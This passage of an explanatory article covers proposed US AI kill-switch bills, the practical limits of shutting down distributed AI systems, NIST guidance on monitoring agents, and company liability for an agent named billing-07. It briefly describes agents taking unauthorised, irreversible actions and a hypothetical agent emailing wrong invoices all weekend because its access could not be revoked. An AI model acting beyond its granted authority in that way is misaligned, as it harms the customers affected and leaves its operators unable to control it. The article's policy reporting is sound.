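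The Senate bill's sponsor, John Kennedy, prefers to leave the switch with the companies. He asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul did. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul worried that an open-ended duty could apply to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

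A more practical objection is that a powerful AI system runs on many machines in many places. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) adds that data centres have backup systems designed to keep work running through an outage. Both points count more against a single physical switch than against the AI Kill Switch Act, which calls for a provider to stop its own service. Anthropic showed in June that a provider can do that. Neither bill would stop a copy of a model that someone else was running.

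WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House had only one week in mid-September to act before breaking until after the November elections. At the end of September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel to study kill switches, two years after vetoing a bill that would have required them.

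### Duties of an ordinary company

The AI Kill Switch Act would place no duty on the company that runs billing-07, so the company wouldn't have to tag its machines, cap its spending or be able to revoke the data-job role. The agent may incorporate a covered model, but the company doesn't offer that model to anyone else, and it earns its revenue from its customers' invoices. A software company that earned $500 million from a product built on a frontier model might be covered.

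The Act could still affect billing-07's company as a customer. The department could identify an account as a risk, and the model provider would need the ability to suspend it.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the most relevant to an ordinary company's cloud account. WLRN reports that the act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on how organisations track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

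Existing law may already require more than these bills would. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made harm from agents' unauthorised, irreversible actions foreseeable, even if nobody could predict the particular action. On their view, a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without measures that limit its authority and let the company revoke that authority. They cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

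Their paper promotes a legal and technical system of their own design, and courts have decided few cases about agents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, will test whether the safeguards of a developer, not a customer, were adequate. But the argument doesn't depend on new legislation. If billing-07 emailed the wrong invoices all weekend because nobody could revoke its access, its operator would struggle to claim, after DN42 and PocketOS, that nobody could have expected an agent to go wrong.
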